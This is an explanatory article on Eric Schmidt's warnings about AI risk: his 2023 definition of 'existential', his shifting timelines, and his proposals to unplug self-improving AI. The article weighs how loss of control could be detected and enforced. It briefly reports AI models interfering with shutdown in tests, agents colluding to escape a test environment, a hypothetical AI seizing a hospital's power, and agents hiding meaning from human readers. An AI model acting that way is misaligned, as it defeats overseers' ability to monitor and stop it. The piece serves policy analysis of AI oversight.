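# Eric Schmidt's public warnings about existential risk from AI

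## What did Schmidt say in May 2023, and what did he mean by "existential risk"?

Eric Schmidt, an American businessman and computer engineer, was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Since the spring of 2023 he has warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could harm or kill very large numbers of people, and he has called this danger "existential". Researchers who study such dangers use the word more narrowly, to mean a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Reading Schmidt's warnings in that sense overstates his claim.

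Schmidt gave his own definition of "existential risk" at a conference of chief executives in London in May 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, six months earlier. In March, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Earlier in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a US Senate committee to regulate the industry.

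### Career and earlier views

Schmidt spoke with authority because he had helped build part of the industry. After stepping down as Google's chief executive, he was executive chairman of Google and then of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. During those years Google bought DeepMind, the British laboratory that now leads its core AI work. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), a panel discussion, he says DeepMind was probably the most important of the many AI start-ups Google acquired.

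He also advised the US government. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and from 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to study AI's implications for defence. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technological competition between the US and China. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. A second book with Kissinger, *Genesis*, followed in 2024. Meanwhile, his family office was investing in AI firms.

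His remarks before 2023 had a different emphasis. In 2017 he said at Princeton that the world was in "the AI century", according to Dylan Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. At an MIT policy meeting in 2022 he asked for a balance between regulation and investment in innovation. In a PBS interview that year, the interviewer read him a line from *The Age of AI* about how people had come to rely on the technology "slowly, almost passively". He answered with the example of Google's search engine, which people did not know they needed until they had it. Schmidt recalled in 2026 that members of the Defense Innovation Board had judged AI too unreliable to make decisions to kill, and had asked for testing, limits on time and place, and a human overseer.

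Control was already a theme, though, when *The Age of AI* was new. Hosting an interview for GZERO Media at the time, Ian Bremmer introduced the book as an attempt to work out whether people could learn to control AI before it learned to control them. The interview's headline, *We have to control AI before it controls us*, attributes a similar warning to Schmidt.

In the spring of 2023, Schmidt began to talk about weapons. At the start of April, according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says the tech sector faces a ‘reckoning’*, he was asking what happens when people fall in love with an AI tutor. A month later, at the Milken Global Conference in California, he suggested that bad actors could use AI to spread misinformation, develop new bioweapons or launch cyberattacks. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI* (2023) quotes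 him there on the industry's recognition of how powerful the technology had become: "I didn't believe this a year ago". It is unclear how much "this" covers, but by his own account his thinking had changed in some way since 2022, which fits his shift from warning about dependence and error to warning about mass harm. His remarks from 2017 and after do not settle whether he had dismissed the danger outright in the mid-2010s.

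### The London remarks

Schmidt made the remarks at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit, almost certainly on Wednesday 24 May 2023. A listing on Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, includes him among the speakers and gives the summit dates as 23 and 24 May. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people* gives the day of his remarks as Tuesday. Bove (2023), in *Society’s refusal to have enough babies is what will save it*, and Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) both give Wednesday, and their writers are unlikely to have mistaken the day because both articles came out that same Wednesday. Asia Business Daily's *Eric Schmidt*, which relies on the Telegraph, also gives the 24th.

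The organisers advertised the sessions as unscripted conversations with the newspaper's editors, which is a reason not to read too much into single words. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, printed the fullest quotations. Schmidt told the audience, "My concern with AI is actually existential," and explained that "existential risk is defined as many, many, many, many people harmed or killed." This is not the accepted definition, though he presented it as such.

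He then named two routes to such harm. The first was that AI systems would find zero-day exploits, attacks that use a software flaw its makers do not yet know about. Every machine running the software stays vulnerable until the makers discover the flaw and customers install a fix. An AI system that found such flaws quickly and in large numbers would give its owner many attacks that nobody had prepared for. The second route was that AI would "discover new kinds of biology". Schmidt does not explain that phrase in the surviving quotations, but he had spoken of new bioweapons three weeks earlier, so he probably meant a new or altered pathogen.

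He placed both scenarios "not today but reasonably soon" and was no more exact than that. Several reporters paraphrased this as "the near future", and none of them quotes him giving a number of years. He acknowledged that the danger did not yet exist: "This is fiction today but the reasoning is likely to be true." (The Washington Examiner and Android Authority quote him as saying "its reasoning".) Once it became real, he continued, people should be ready to make sure that the systems were "not misused by evil people".

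Schmidt compared AI with nuclear weapons to explain why controlling its spread would be, in NDTV's paraphrase, extremely difficult. He said nuclear technology depended on enriched uranium, a scarce material, and he credited the difficulty of getting it with keeping people alive. Enriched uranium is slow and expensive to make, and states can watch for the plants that make it in other countries. Once someone has built a piece of software, however, copying it costs next to nothing.

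Schmidt was vague about what governments should do. He doubted that the US would set up a new agency to regulate AI, as Altman had just proposed, and called the matter "a broader question for society". NDTV's reporter wrote that he called for regulation, but did not quote him doing so. Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) reported him as saying that governments needed to prevent misuse, but in his own sentence he said only that "we" must be ready. Nine days earlier, Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, had reported that he wanted that job left to the technology companies.

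Some of the coverage also misstated Schmidt's view on jobs. At the same event, he rejected the fear of mass unemployment, arguing that birth rates had fallen so low that there would be "too many jobs and not enough people" for at least 30 years. The headline on Bove's article turned this into a claim that low birth rates would save society from "the existential threat of A.I.", although Schmidt's argument concerned the labour market, not cyberattacks or pathogens. Android Authority listed massive job losses among his worries, which is close to the opposite of what he said.

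### Two definitions

Researchers' use of the term "existential risk" goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work in the early 2000s. An existential catastrophe, in this sense, is one from which humanity never recovers. Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse from which civilisation could never rebuild would also count, as would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. Schmidt's definition leaves out recovery and depends only on how many people suffer, with no threshold for "many".

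Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the resulting epidemic kills ten million people, or roughly 0.1% of humanity. By Schmidt's wording, this would clearly be an existential catastrophe, as would the Second World War, which killed several times as many people. The epidemic would not be one by the standard definition, because 99.9% of people would survive, along with their governments, universities and farms, and the world would probably recover within some decades. It could become existential in the standard sense only if it set off something much worse, such as a nuclear war that permanently ended civilisation.

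Schmidt's claim is therefore weaker than it sounds. His sense of existential catastrophe includes any event that kills very many people, and most such events would not cause human extinction. So the chance of a catastrophe in his sense is at least as high as the chance of extinction, and it may be far higher. Someone could accept everything he said in London and still think extinction by AI is close to impossible.

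The distinction between mass death and extinction affects policy. Survivors of a terrible attack can investigate and tighten the rules before the next one, but extinction leaves nobody to learn from the mistake, so people who worry about it want safeguards that work on the first attempt. There is still a case for Schmidt's looser usage, since an audience of chief executives didn't need the distinction and ten million deaths would justify a great deal of prevention whatever we call them.

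On 30 May, six days after the London session, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* used the stricter language. It said that mitigating the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The large group of scientists and executives who signed it included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and several people from Google, such as James Manyika, a senior vice-president.

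Schmidt's name is not among the hundreds that the Center, a non-profit organisation, displayed on its website in October 2024, though the page had a button for showing more names, so the list may not have been complete. His absence is weak evidence of his views, because he may have disagreed with the word "extinction", or nobody may have asked him to sign. Nor does it suggest a quarrel with the organisers. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in March 2025 he issued a joint warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks.

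### Misuse and loss of control

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists malicious use and misinformation among the "immediate AI risks", and distinguishes these from the threat to human existence, which comes from what future AI systems might do. Schmidt tends not to separate malicious use from existential risk. Most of what he called existential in London would fall under "immediate AI risks".

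Misuse means that a person with bad intentions uses an AI system and the system complies. Loss of control means that the system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The remedies differ and can conflict. Restricting access, training systems to refuse dangerous requests, and repairing software before attackers reach it all help against misuse. Reliable obedience is a large part of the goal in preventing loss of control, but a system that obeyed every instruction perfectly would be ideal for a terrorist.

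Schmidt's London remarks are mainly about misuse. In his account, the harm comes when "evil people" use the discoveries, although his description of AI systems making those discoveries can sound like machines acting alone. The uranium comparison also concerns misuse, since scarcity keeps a weapon away from people who want it but would offer little protection against a weapon with its own aims. None of the quotations from that day describes an AI system turning on its operators.

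Altman used the same phrase that week to mean something else. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Former Google CEO Calls AI An ‘Existential Risk’* quotes his blog post from that Monday on "the possibility of existential risk" from superintelligence. A newspaper reader could have seen both men's warnings within three days and assumed they meant the same thing.

Schmidt addressed loss of control more directly in 2024, when he said that people might have to unplug systems that improve themselves. He discussed it most fully at the museum debate in March 2026 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares argued that a system much smarter than people and pursuing the wrong goals would, even without malice, transform the world for its own purposes, and that people would "die as a side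 effect". Schmidt replied that today's systems do not set their own objectives, and that superintelligence, if it ever came, "can be contained". But he said humanity would have to decide what to allow at the point of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors and each improvement helps with the next. He therefore recognises loss of control as a separate danger but thinks it manageable, a much milder view than "existential" suggests.

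Schmidt does not seem ever to have put a number on these risks, though it is hard to be sure because he speaks in public so often. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates from others. Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Musk gives as much as 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". People in the field call such a figure p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine it. The estimates also cover different events, since Amodei's "badly" need not mean extinction. A percentage from Schmidt would be even harder to compare with them as long as he counted any disaster with very many victims as existential. The closest he came to an estimate in London was the word "likely", but he applied it to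 the reasoning behind his scenarios and gave no odds that anyone would carry out the attacks.

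## How soon did he expect the danger?

In London, Schmidt had said only "reasonably soon". He gave a more specific timeframe six months later, on 28 November 2023, when the journalist Mike Allen interviewed him at the Axios AI+ Summit in Washington. Axios (2023) reported the next day that Schmidt thought the guardrails AI companies add to their products "aren't enough" to control capabilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years.

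That sentence is mostly Axios's paraphrase. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, printed his answers at greater length, and in that version the five to ten years refer to something more specific. Schmidt first said that "we're going to be fine for some years" because so many capable people were paying attention. He expected that to change "when the computers can begin to set their own objective function". An objective function is the measure of success a system works towards, such as winning a game or predicting the next word, and people choose it. Schmidt said that whenever an AI system did something bad in 2023, a human had made it do so. That would no longer be true if a machine chose its own aims. He imagined a closely guarded supercomputer that one day discovers access to weapons, with nobody sure that it would tell the truth.

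Asked when that day would come, Schmidt first said "it depends", then gave his own estimate of "five to ten" years. He said the answer two years earlier had been 20 years, as "it had always been", but now it looked like ten or less, and some people believed it was "two, three, four years" away.

Counted from that day, Schmidt's estimate runs from late 2028 to late 2033, and the one he attributed to other people runs from late 2025 to late 2027. Both estimate when a machine will be able to choose its own aims. It might do so for years without hurting anyone, and the misuse he had warned of in London doesn't require such a machine.

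### From "five to ten" to "five"

The Hill's *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years* (2023) gives the full range in its opening sentence, but only the earliest date in its headline. Axios had written that "some experts" thought the moment was two to four years away, but The Hill attributed this view to experts in general. Axios's 20-year figure also referred to computers making their own decisions, whereas The Hill wrote that experts had expected AI to endanger humanity in 20 years.

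Hot Air's *Ex-Google CEO Says AI Could Be Worse Than Hiroshima in 5 Years* strayed much further from what Schmidt had said. He had mentioned Hiroshima to show how long treaties take, and neither Axios nor MeriTalk quotes him comparing AI's damage to the bomb's. The post took the five-year figure from the Daily Mail, which had put "endanger" in quotation marks, though Axios had not quoted him using the word. The post also claimed that he once expected machines with their own agenda in thirty to fifty years and now thought they might already exist, but he had said 20 years, and that we would be fine for some time yet.

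### Two dates from 2024

The following April, Schmidt debated Yoshua Bengio at the TIME100 Summit in New York. According to TIME's *Eric Schmidt and Yoshua Bengio Debate How Much A.I. Should Scare Us* (2024), he said companies had about three to five years before they really needed to "get their act together", because bigger ethical issues would emerge then. Bengio called that "very fast". Schmidt's estimate is a deadline for preparation and gives little indication of what would happen to a company that missed it.

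A month later, in the interview published as Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Schmidt said he expected three developments to change the world in "three or four years": models that could take in unlimited text, agents that could learn new things, and software written on request. He said millions of agents would eventually start working together, and that some people believed they would develop their own language. He called the point where people could no longer understand the agents "the limit".

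The interviewer, Nathan Gardels, asked how far off "that future" was. Schmidt replied that it was reasonable to expect we would be in "this new world within five years, not 10". It is unclear which world he meant. He had just said that agents with the abilities he had described would arrive in the next few years, which suggests he meant ordinary cooperation between agents, which would be a commercial product. But Gardels asked his question straight after Schmidt's remark about the limit, so Schmidt may also have been dating the arrival of agents that nobody understood, which by his account would be a reason to consider pulling the plug.

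### The San Francisco consensus

From April 2025, Schmidt presented most of his dates as the "San Francisco consensus", a name he chose because everyone who believed in the timetable lived there. He described it at an event held by his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, a web page, includes an extract from the talk. Within one year, AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human ones, and AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics. Within three to five years there would be AGI, which he defined as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist or politician. This is a higher bar than the usual one of matching people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence, smarter than the sum of humans, would arrive within six years, "just based on scaling", meaning that developers would need more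 data, chips and electricity, but no fundamentally new idea.

City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* presented Schmidt's line that computers "don't have to listen to us anymore" as describing systems already beginning to operate independently. In the extract, he says this about superintelligence, which according to the consensus was up to six years away.

Schmidt sometimes talks as though he believes the timetable. He introduced the one-year forecasts with "we believe, as an industry", and he tells governments to get organised. But in Paris that July, he said "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true", as quoted by Sadki (2025) in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. In an episode released that November by Moonshots Podcast (2025), he disagreed more directly, saying that people in San Francisco expected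 superintelligence within three to four years but "I personally think it'll be longer than that."

He also explained why, saying that a computer holding everything people knew in 1902 could not invent relativity. Developers train today's systems towards fixed objectives, whereas very creative people change the objective as they work, often because they notice that a mechanism from one field will solve a problem in another. Searching for such connections by brute force would take far too much computing power. He concluded that "we probably need another algorithmic breakthrough", and nobody can predict when one will come. His conclusion contradicts the consensus's central claim that scaling alone will be enough.

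A month later he published *The San Francisco Consensus*, an essay in the second volume of the Digitalist Papers, a collection from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). In it he describes "many now seeing superintelligence emerging within two to five years" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Schmidt adds that wide acceptance does not make the view true, and recalls that many in Silicon Valley had been too optimistic about the internet's effects on society. He also notes that some leading thinkers doubt that large language models can lead to AGI.

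His own date for superintelligence is less clear. In Paris he said "I think this will occur within a decade", which would mean by mid-2035. But he described superintelligence there as the ability to prove something true in a way no human could understand, and a system might do that in mathematics while remaining mediocre at biology or politics. The Paris organisers' summary gives his personal estimate as about six years, for the transformation of the world rather than for superintelligence. In Sadki's quotation, six years is the upper end of what other people believe, so the organisers may have mistaken it for his own view.

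On balance, he reports the consensus more than he endorses it. He agrees with it about where AI is heading but doubts that AI will get there so soon. Listeners could easily miss his doubts, because he often states the dates first and the doubts later, or on another occasion. Fair Observer's *Will AGI Draft a Declaration of Artificial Independence?* (2025), a satirical column on the April talk, treats the entire forecast as Schmidt's personal vision.

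| Date | Occasion | What exactly he dated | Whose estimate | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Axios AI+ Summit | Computers setting their own objectives | His own | Late 2028 to late 2033 |
| Nov 2023 | Axios AI+ Summit | The same | Some experts | Late 2025 to late 2027 |
| Apr 2024 | TIME100 Summit | Companies needing to "get their act together" | His own | Apr 2027 to Apr 2029 |
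| May 2024 | Noema interview | A world of cooperating agents | His own | By May 2029 |
| Apr 2025 | Think-tank event | AI replacing most programmers and matching top mathematics students | "We", the industry | By Apr 2026 |
| Apr 2025 | Think-tank event | AGI | Consensus | Apr 2028 to Apr 2030 |
| Apr 2025 | Think-tank event | Superintelligence | Consensus | By Apr 2031 |
| Jul 2025 | RAISE Summit, Paris | "The entire world will change" | Consensus | Mid-2027 to mid-2031 |
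| Jul 2025 | RAISE Summit, Paris | Superintelligence | His own | By mid-2035 |
| Jul 2025 | LinkedIn post | Specialised AI "savants" in every field | His own | By Jul 2030 |
| Nov 2025 | Moonshots podcast | Superintelligence | Consensus; he expects it later | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Dec 2025 | Harvard forum | AI that learns on its own | Unclear | By Dec 2029 |
| Dec 2025 | Stanford essay | Superintelligence | Many AI experts | Late 2027 to late 2030 |
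| Mar 2026 | Abundance Summit | Superintelligence | Consensus | Early 2028 to early 2029 |

### One forecast or several?

The dates Schmidt gave concern at least five different things: machines that choose their own aims, agents that cooperate, AI that improves itself, AGI and superintelligence. In 2023 he gave his own estimate of "five to ten" years for machines choosing their own aims. The "two to three" years he cited in 2026 was other people's estimate for superintelligence, so the two figures don't show that his own estimate shortened.

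The dates have moved much less when forecasts of the same kind are compared. The people whose views Schmidt reports expected superintelligence by 2031 when he spoke in April 2025. When he spoke in March 2026, the forecast was 2028 or early 2029, so the latest date had moved about two years earlier. His own estimates have no clear trend. The biggest change he has described, from 20 years to ten or less, came before any of his own estimates.

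It can also be unclear whether a forecast is Schmidt's own. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reported that he predicted AI would learn on its own in four years, but it quotes him as saying "the belief is that this is coming", which sounds like the consensus again. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Teaching Itself?* gave the same forecast as two to four years. The prediction about savants is more clearly his. In the LinkedIn post, quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that it was "reasonable to predict" them within five years.

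A forecast from October 2026 suggests a longer timeline. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Schmidt's interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager, reports that experts expect AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036, which would be much later than the consensus. The summary does not quote him on this, and "experts" may be the writer's own interpretation, so it is weak evidence that he has become more cautious.

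### The forecasts in December 2026

Only Schmidt's one-year forecasts from April 2025 have reached their end dates. The one about mathematics was right. By July 2025 he was already saying that Google's mathematics model performed at the 90th percentile of graduate students, and according to the October 2026 summary, AI had solved ten high-level problems in a month, all long thought unsolvable.

Schmidt's prediction that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year was right about AI's ability to do the work but wrong about how many programmers it would replace. In March 2026, he said of AI's programming, "There's not a thing that I could do that it cannot do" (The Singju Post, 2026). He described a programmer who writes a specification and a test in the evening, goes to bed, and finds the finished software in the morning. But he expected the very best programmers to become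 more valuable, since people still had to control the systems, and he saw effects on jobs only in software and some customer service.

Schmidt gave no firm dates for his London examples, software flaws and new biology, but he later explained why the software threat should come first. On the Moonshots podcast he said AI would improve fastest in mathematics and software because a computer can check the answers, so a system can keep trying and learning without waiting for physical experiments. He was "sorry to say" that cyber attacks are in the same category. A machine can find out in seconds whether an exploit works. Biology is slower because experiments require growing cells.

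Schmidt's prediction that AI would find zero-day vulnerabilities, which he called "fiction today" in May 2023, came true in under three years. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and first gave access to companies that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws.

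Progress in biology has been less dramatic. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had run about 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. So AI does now "discover new kinds of biology", in a modest sense. Neither result shows that it can produce a pathogen capable of killing many people, and neither technology has caused the mass deaths in Schmidt's definition of existential risk.

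Most of the other forecasts could still come true on time. The period Schmidt gave in his own 2023 estimate for machines that set their own objectives does not begin until late 2028. The two-to-four-year estimate he reported from others has about a year left, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted in August that humans still select research goals. A late-November post on X, reproduced in Mark's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026), quotes Schmidt as saying that recursive self-improvement is "occurring now, this month". That would mean the Harvard forecast came true three years early, but the post does not give the occasion on which he said it.

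Specialists also disagree about how soon AGI in Schmidt's demanding sense might arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two of them for the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil said around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%. AI smarter than all of humanity together would be even harder to build, so the earliest consensus dates for superintelligence look optimistic, but not absurd.

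Several of Schmidt's statements can never be scored, because nobody can say on what day companies needed to get their act together or when the entire world has changed. The Noema forecast may already have come true if it meant agents working together, but probably hasn't if it meant agents whose communication nobody understands. He gave no date for the event closest to his London warning, a biological or nuclear attack brought about by AI and bad enough to make governments cooperate. Asked about such an attack in March 2026, he said, "My sense is that will happen, but I don't know when."

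## When did he say AI should be unplugged, and would that work?

Schmidt talked about unplugging AI on at least three occasions between late 2023 and the end of 2024. Each time he meant future systems, not the ones that existed then. His condition for unplugging them varied, and was either that computers were talking in a language people couldn't follow or that a system was improving itself.

Schmidt probably first said AI should be unplugged in a Harvard talk called "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead". A user named Nikola posted a partial transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum without giving the talk's date. The talk was most likely the Institute of Politics event of 11 October 2023, where the political scientist Graham Allison interviewed Schmidt. Martinez (2023), in *Former CEO and Chairman of Google Eric Schmidt Talks AI*, and Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) both cover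 that event, but neither gives its title or mentions unplugging, so the match isn't certain.

In Nikola's transcript, Schmidt said people are safe as long as the system "isn't busy learning on its own". He expected AGI within a few years. Some years after that, he said, computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people couldn't understand, and their collective intelligence would rise very rapidly. His "retort" to this scenario was "We're going to unplug them all."

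That sounds like a reassuring prediction that people would act in time, but Schmidt then explained why the scenario was dangerous. In his example, an evil person tells a computer to learn everything and try really hard. It learns French, science and politics, and eventually discovers that it depends on electric power. Wanting a bigger supply, it breaks into a hospital's systems and takes the power meant for the hospital. Schmidt said most people in the industry who had thought about this expected "a very serious regulatory response" once self-improvement began, and he agreed.

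### The Noema argument

He gave a fuller version in the interview Noema published in May 2024. He started with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the window has no limit, a user can keep feeding the model's answers back in and asking what to do next. His example was a recipe for making a drug: buy these materials, buy a mixing pan, mix for a given time. He expected that within five years models would produce 1,000-step recipes for problems in medicine, materials science and climate change.

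He next described agents, which he defined as language models that can learn something new. An agent might read all of chemistry, form hypotheses, test them in a laboratory and add the results to what it knows. The last ability, which he called "text to action", was writing software on request at any hour. A system with all of these abilities could follow a long plan, learn as it went and build any software it needed.

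Schmidt thinks of unplugging AI only when the agents of many different people work together on a new problem and develop a private language. That language would take them past what he called "the limit, in my view".

The weakest step is the idea that agents would develop a language people can't read. Schmidt attributes it to others and gives no reason for it. One possible reason is that English is a wordy way for machines to exchange information, so agents that developers reward for speed might drift towards something shorter. Schmidt also doesn't explain why such a language would be dangerous. Computers constantly exchange encrypted data that no person can read, and this is usually harmless. But if people couldn't read the agents' messages, they would lose a chance to catch a bad plan before the agents carried it out.

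Schmidt listed recursive self-improvement separately, as a long-term threat in which a model "just learns and gets smarter and smarter". He said that this, or interaction between agents, would bring dangers that he and his colleagues weren't ready to discuss with the Chinese or anyone else, "because we don't understand them".

It is unclear from the 2024 interview whether Schmidt was recommending that anyone pull the plug, because Noema printed his words as questions: "What should we do? Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, the interviewer, Gardels (2026), quoted the same passage as a recommendation, "you know what we should do? Pull the plug", and linked to a video clip. The later wording is probably closer to what Schmidt said, because Noema edited the original interview for clarity and brevity.

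The old passage then circulated as news. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Bosnian report that cites the Times of India, described Schmidt's "dramatic advice" as coming just as AI researchers were speaking out and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Schmidt had given the advice more than two years earlier. A reader who thought it was new would count his five years from September 2026 and get 2031 instead of the correct 2029.

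### The ABC interview

On 15 December 2024, George Stephanopoulos interviewed Schmidt on ABC about his book *Genesis*. Stephanopoulos read out a sentence from the book saying that machines that could find their own objectives were not far away. Schmidt replied that computers would soon be "running on their own, deciding what they want to do". He said this would happen through a series of decisions, as people gave agents more and more powerful goals until somebody told a computer to learn everything and do everything. He called that "a dangerous point" and said that once a system could improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it."

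Schmidt no longer mentioned a private language and now gave self-improvement as the reason to act. His wording was also milder than at Harvard, since thinking seriously about unplugging a machine doesn't commit anyone to doing it. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reported the remark as a caution that AI "might need a kill switch", a term Schmidt hadn't used. A kill switch is a device that somebody has built and tested, and Schmidt hadn't described anything that specific.

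### How would anyone know?

Schmidt mentions three possible triggers for unplugging AI systems: improving themselves, communicating in ways people can't understand, and choosing their own goals. He tends not to distinguish between them, but they could happen years apart, and people would have to look for them in different ways.

A company should be able to detect self-improvement from its own records, by counting how much of its code AI writes, how many experiments AI designs and how quickly each model follows the last. But these numbers rise gradually, and no particular value marks the point where help with research becomes self-improvement. Schmidt's own statements illustrate the problem. In April 2025, according to the extract on *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said that computers were generating 10% to 20% of the code in OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programmes, and added,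 "That's called recursive self improvement." City AM quotes him from the same talk as saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement". But that December he told his Harvard audience, "This is not true today," according to The Harvard Crimson.

By March 2026 he had a stricter test. In the talk that The Singju Post transcribed, he said he had just spent a week reviewing work on self-improvement and had found only limited laboratory cases that were "kind of demos". He said real self-improvement would mean a system that could obey the instruction "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned", which no system could yet do. A regulator who applied his April 2025 definition would have considered switching off the leading laboratories' systems that spring, but the stricter test had still not been met a year later.

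Communication is easier to check. Engineers can record every message between agents and test whether someone who reads them can predict what the agents will do next. If readers start to predict wrongly, the agents have passed Schmidt's limit. The test could miss agents that hide a second meaning in ordinary English. Developers can also act before this trigger occurs by requiring agents to write in plain language, though the agents will then work more slowly.

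A system's choice of its own goals is the hardest to observe, because testers have to infer goals from behaviour, for instance by checking whether a system keeps pursuing something that nobody asked for. In the hospital story, a person gave the computer its goal, to learn everything, and the computer chose only the means. Schmidt's most vivid example of danger therefore doesn't require a machine that sets its own goals, and a regulator who watched only for such a machine would miss it.

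At Harvard in December 2025, Schmidt said that somebody would have to raise their hand and say "We just went too far", but he acknowledged, "It is not agreed to where that point is."

### Who would pull the plug?

Schmidt didn't say who would do the unplugging in any of the three sets of remarks about it. Today it would usually be the company that runs the system, since it owns or rents the computers. But he told Noema he suspected that the US and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers, capable of inventing things on their own, and would keep them on army bases behind barbed wire and machine guns. A government could switch off one of these computers with a single order.

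The US government might not want to unplug AI. Later in the ABC interview, Schmidt said that AI systems might begin to do their own research within a year or two. A million artificial scientists would then replace a thousand human ones, and competitors would find it very hard to catch up. He thought it "crucial that America wins this race". In his view, then, the development that should make people consider unplugging AI would also win the race. A president who agreed with him on both points would have to give up the lead just as America gained it, and would probably do so only with good evidence that China had stopped too.

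Companies have a similar problem. Schmidt told Stephanopoulos that competition was fierce enough for one of them to skip its safety tests. Investment makes the problem worse. *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said in August 2026 that recursive self-improvement was the core investment thesis behind the whole industry's capital spending. Google alone was spending about $200 billion that year on data centres and equipment, and Sekhon admitted that revenue from AI did not yet justify such sums. A company that unplugged its AI when it began to improve itself would be switching off the product just as investors expected it to make money.

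Copies also make unplugging harder. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so if the company that released it switches off its own computers, everybody else's copies will keep running. Schmidt told Noema that such models go straight to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that nearly all the work he had seen on his latest trip to China had started from Western open-source models. Martinez reports that at the October 2023 forum, Schmidt said the systems "will not be manageable" as training got cheaper. Thieves who copied a closed model's parameters would create the same problem.

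Unplugging an AI system also gets harder as people come to depend on it. Switching off a laboratory experiment inconveniences a few researchers, but switching off a system that hospitals, banks and power companies use every day could kill people. The people in charge would have to weigh that known risk against a danger they couldn't yet see. Unplugging becomes more dangerous with every new customer, so if nobody does it early, people may not dare to do it later.

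Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system wouldn't be able to counter our efforts to unplug it, which is the objection that researchers on loss of control would raise first. Schmidt answered, "Well, in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug metaphorically", and moved on to the benefits of having "a polymath in your pocket". He didn't say whether unplugging the system would work. Confino wrote that people needed to make sure the AI couldn't counteract a shutdown, which is sensible, but Schmidt hadn't said how to do that. His hospital story strengthens the objection, since a computer that can break into somebody else's power supply won't stop when its owner cuts off the first one. Researchers have seen AI models interfere with shutdown in tests, and Gardels writes that 1,200 agents colluded to escape a test environment at OpenAI.

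### A stopping point fixed in advance

A better version of the idea is for companies and governments to decide now what would make them stop. People are bad at stopping when they stand to make money and the evidence is ambiguous. If companies and governments have already published a threshold, the argument will be about whether the system has reached it, and employees or regulators can point to the promise.

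For most of the trading day, US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Nobody has to persuade traders to stop or decide during a crash how large a fall justifies a halt. The halt works because the threshold is a number, the rule binds every exchange at once and everyone knows when trading will resume. Schmidt's proposal has none of these features so far, but it could in principle acquire them.

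A commitment would also be useful because engineers would have to build the switch, test it against systems that might resist, and keep hospitals and power grids able to run without AI. Several of the objections get much weaker if the rule applies before release, because a model still in training sits in a known set of data centres, has no customers and, if security is good, has no copies elsewhere. Rivals would still be a problem, and the system might already be clever enough to hide what it can do.

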